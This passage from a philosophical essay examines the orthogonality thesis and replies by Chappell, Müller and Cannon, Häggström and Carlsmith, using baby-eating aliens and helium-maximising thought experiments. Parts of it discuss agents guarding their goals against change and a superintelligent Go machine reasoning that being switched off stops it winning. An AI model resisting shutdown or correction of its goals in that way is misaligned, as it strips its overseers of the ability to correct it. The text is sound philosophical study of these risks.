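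The thesis does not contradict Chappell, because Bostrom separates intelligence from reason. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He says that some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding, and gives Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday Indifference as an example. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this man is irrational. He needs only the claim that the man could be excellent at planning, and so very intelligent, even if he is irrational.

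Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them is bound to act on them. An agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to understand those facts. Chappell can therefore accept the whole thesis. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, whereas he is discussing which goals are reasonable. A mathematician can be both brilliant and cruel, but this doesn't show that cruelty is as reasonable as kindness.

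Bostrom focuses on intelligence because he wants to predict what different systems would do. He argues that agents usually have reason to protect their goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. There are exceptions, such as an agent that needs partners and might make itself value keeping its promises for their own sake so that others would trust it. But if we offered the coherent Babyeater a pill that would make him merciful, we should expect him to refuse unless we offered him something in return, because taking it would lead him to eat fewer babies. We would predict this whether or not we thought his goal was contrary to reason.

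The verdict helps us predict what an agent will do only if we also know something about its psychology. If we knew that a species readily notices suffering and responds to it, we might expect it to abandon baby-eating once it had enough food. Some of the parents in Yudkowsky's story might do so, since they love their young. We have no similar reason to expect the coherent Babyeater to stop.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

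Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise of the usual argument for the danger is that such machines may well arrive and escape our control, and the second is that they could have any goal. According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

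Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved machine for playing the board game Go. The usual argument assumes that this machine could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They point out that an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point, and let the child win.

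Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from coming to accept it. A superintelligent machine could consider whether it should stop caring about Go. But it would need a standard for comparing goals, and until it changed its goal, that standard would be which choice leads to more wins. The chess example doesn't show otherwise, because the adult probably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began.

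Part of Häggström's reply assumes too much. He says that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for the Go machine, because to that machine "negative utility" means winning fewer games. A defender of the value-based view would say that the machine is using the term to talk about something else. But Häggström doesn't need his claim about what the term means. He also considers a machine that knows that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and says it would probably respond "so what".

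He admits that his reply would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would act on once it did. Chappell believes in objective normative truths, but he doesn't think that every intelligent agent has the concepts needed to discover them, so his view gives Müller and Cannon little help. They are right that humans sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but this doesn't show that every intelligent mind would, let alone that it would revise them for the better.

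The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that "any goal is as good as any other", though Müller and Cannon also summarise Bostrom's view as implying this. If the thesis did imply it, anyone who accepted the thesis would have to reject the charge against the Babyeater.

### Carlsmith and the helium makers

If intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent will care about the right things, humans may care about the wrong ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks us to imagine that what we really ought to do is make as much helium as possible. We might understand a proof of this, and everything else about the universe, and still not care about helium. Aliens who saw its importance would be horrified to watch us waste our time on love and games. Carlsmith worries about being alienated in this way from what he ought to do, so that even if he did the right thing, he could never do it wholeheartedly.

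The worry about alienation arises for realists who think someone could understand a reason completely and remain unmoved. Carlsmith is more attracted to the idea that anyone who really saw what was good would come to care about it, but he finds it hard to explain how a fact could have this effect on every possible mind. A desire-based view prevents the alienation, but it implies that an ideally coherent machine that wants only paperclips ought to make them, even if that requires killing someone.

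One of Carlsmith's readers, a realist, replied that if he didn't care about helium, he would conclude that his motivations were broken and try to repair them, though he wouldn't be to blame for the fault. Carlsmith thought this was sensible, but still found it strange that someone could understand everything about reality and be unable to see what was good about helium.

"Broken" is a slightly misleading word here. A broken clock fails to do what its maker designed it to do, but a native Babyeater's mind may work just as natural selection shaped it. Realists who call such a Babyeater broken should mean that he fails to respond to reasons, not that he has a disease. To claim that he has a disease, they would need evidence about his biology, and that evidence might well show that he is healthy.

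Chappell replies in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) that we needn't take the possibility seriously in our own case. He thinks the basic truths about what matters could not have been different, and that we already know pain is bad and helium is not the ultimate good. He prefers to rule out helium on the grounds that people matter and helium doesn't, rather than on the grounds that we could never care about it so much. Unlike the alternative, his explanation lets us say that a fool is mistaken if he would want nothing but helium however long he reflected.

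He does give some credence to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, although he is nearly certain that he wouldn't accept it even after ideal reflection. If it were true, he would be slightly wrong about what matters, but not completely cut off from it.

On Chappell's view, the Babyeater has suffered roughly what Carlsmith fears for humans. This won't reassure anyone who doubts that humans had the better starting points. Samuel argues that philosophers should worry about theories that alienate an agent from her reasons or from other people. A Babyeater who spared a child only because he had read a proof that he should might suffer from both kinds of alienation, though the child would still be better off.

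### Blaming him and stopping him

Müller and Cannon describe two standard conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. The first concerns what he should have known at the time. The second requires that he was responsive to reasons for and against the action, including moral reasons. The coherent Babyeater knows that the children are terrified, so he can't plead ignorance of the ordinary facts, though misleading moral teaching might still excuse some Babyeaters. He responds to many reasons. For example, he would put a child down and run if a warship appeared. But if nothing could lead him to give any weight to the child's terror, he doesn't meet the second condition.

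We call his desire contrary to reason because he fails to respond to the child's terror, but if he is unable to respond to it, he is harder to blame. As with a person born unable to follow an argument, the criticism still stands, but it makes less sense to resent him or demand an apology, because he would not understand what he was apologising for.

Suppose Carlsmith's aliens were right that helium matters, but no human could see that it did. We would think it unjust of them to resent us, even if they had every reason to take over our factories. This suggests that we should not resent the Babyeater for failing to see what matters.

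But someone who can't feel the appeal of doing the right thing may still be able to do it. In Carlsmith's story, some people make helium simply because they know they should. A Babyeater who became convinced that he had decisive reason to stop could likewise put down his knife without feeling any pity. If he were convinced and carried on anyway, we could blame him, and he would no longer be coherent. The coherent Babyeater isn't convinced, so if he also can't be convinced, it is hard to see what we could be asking of him by blaming him.

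Whether to stop the Babyeater is a separate question from whether his goal is contrary to reason. The Fibonacci machine's goal may be as unreasonable as it looks, but if nobody minds the writing, there is no need to interfere. A father who wants to save his sick daughter has an excellent goal, but we should still stop him if he tries to steal another child's medicine. The reason to stop the Babyeater is what he will do to the children, and it is just as strong if he can't help what he wants. The officers of a passing ship could also deter him by threatening his telescope, without deciding whether he deserves it, since he values his clear nights and would understand the threat.
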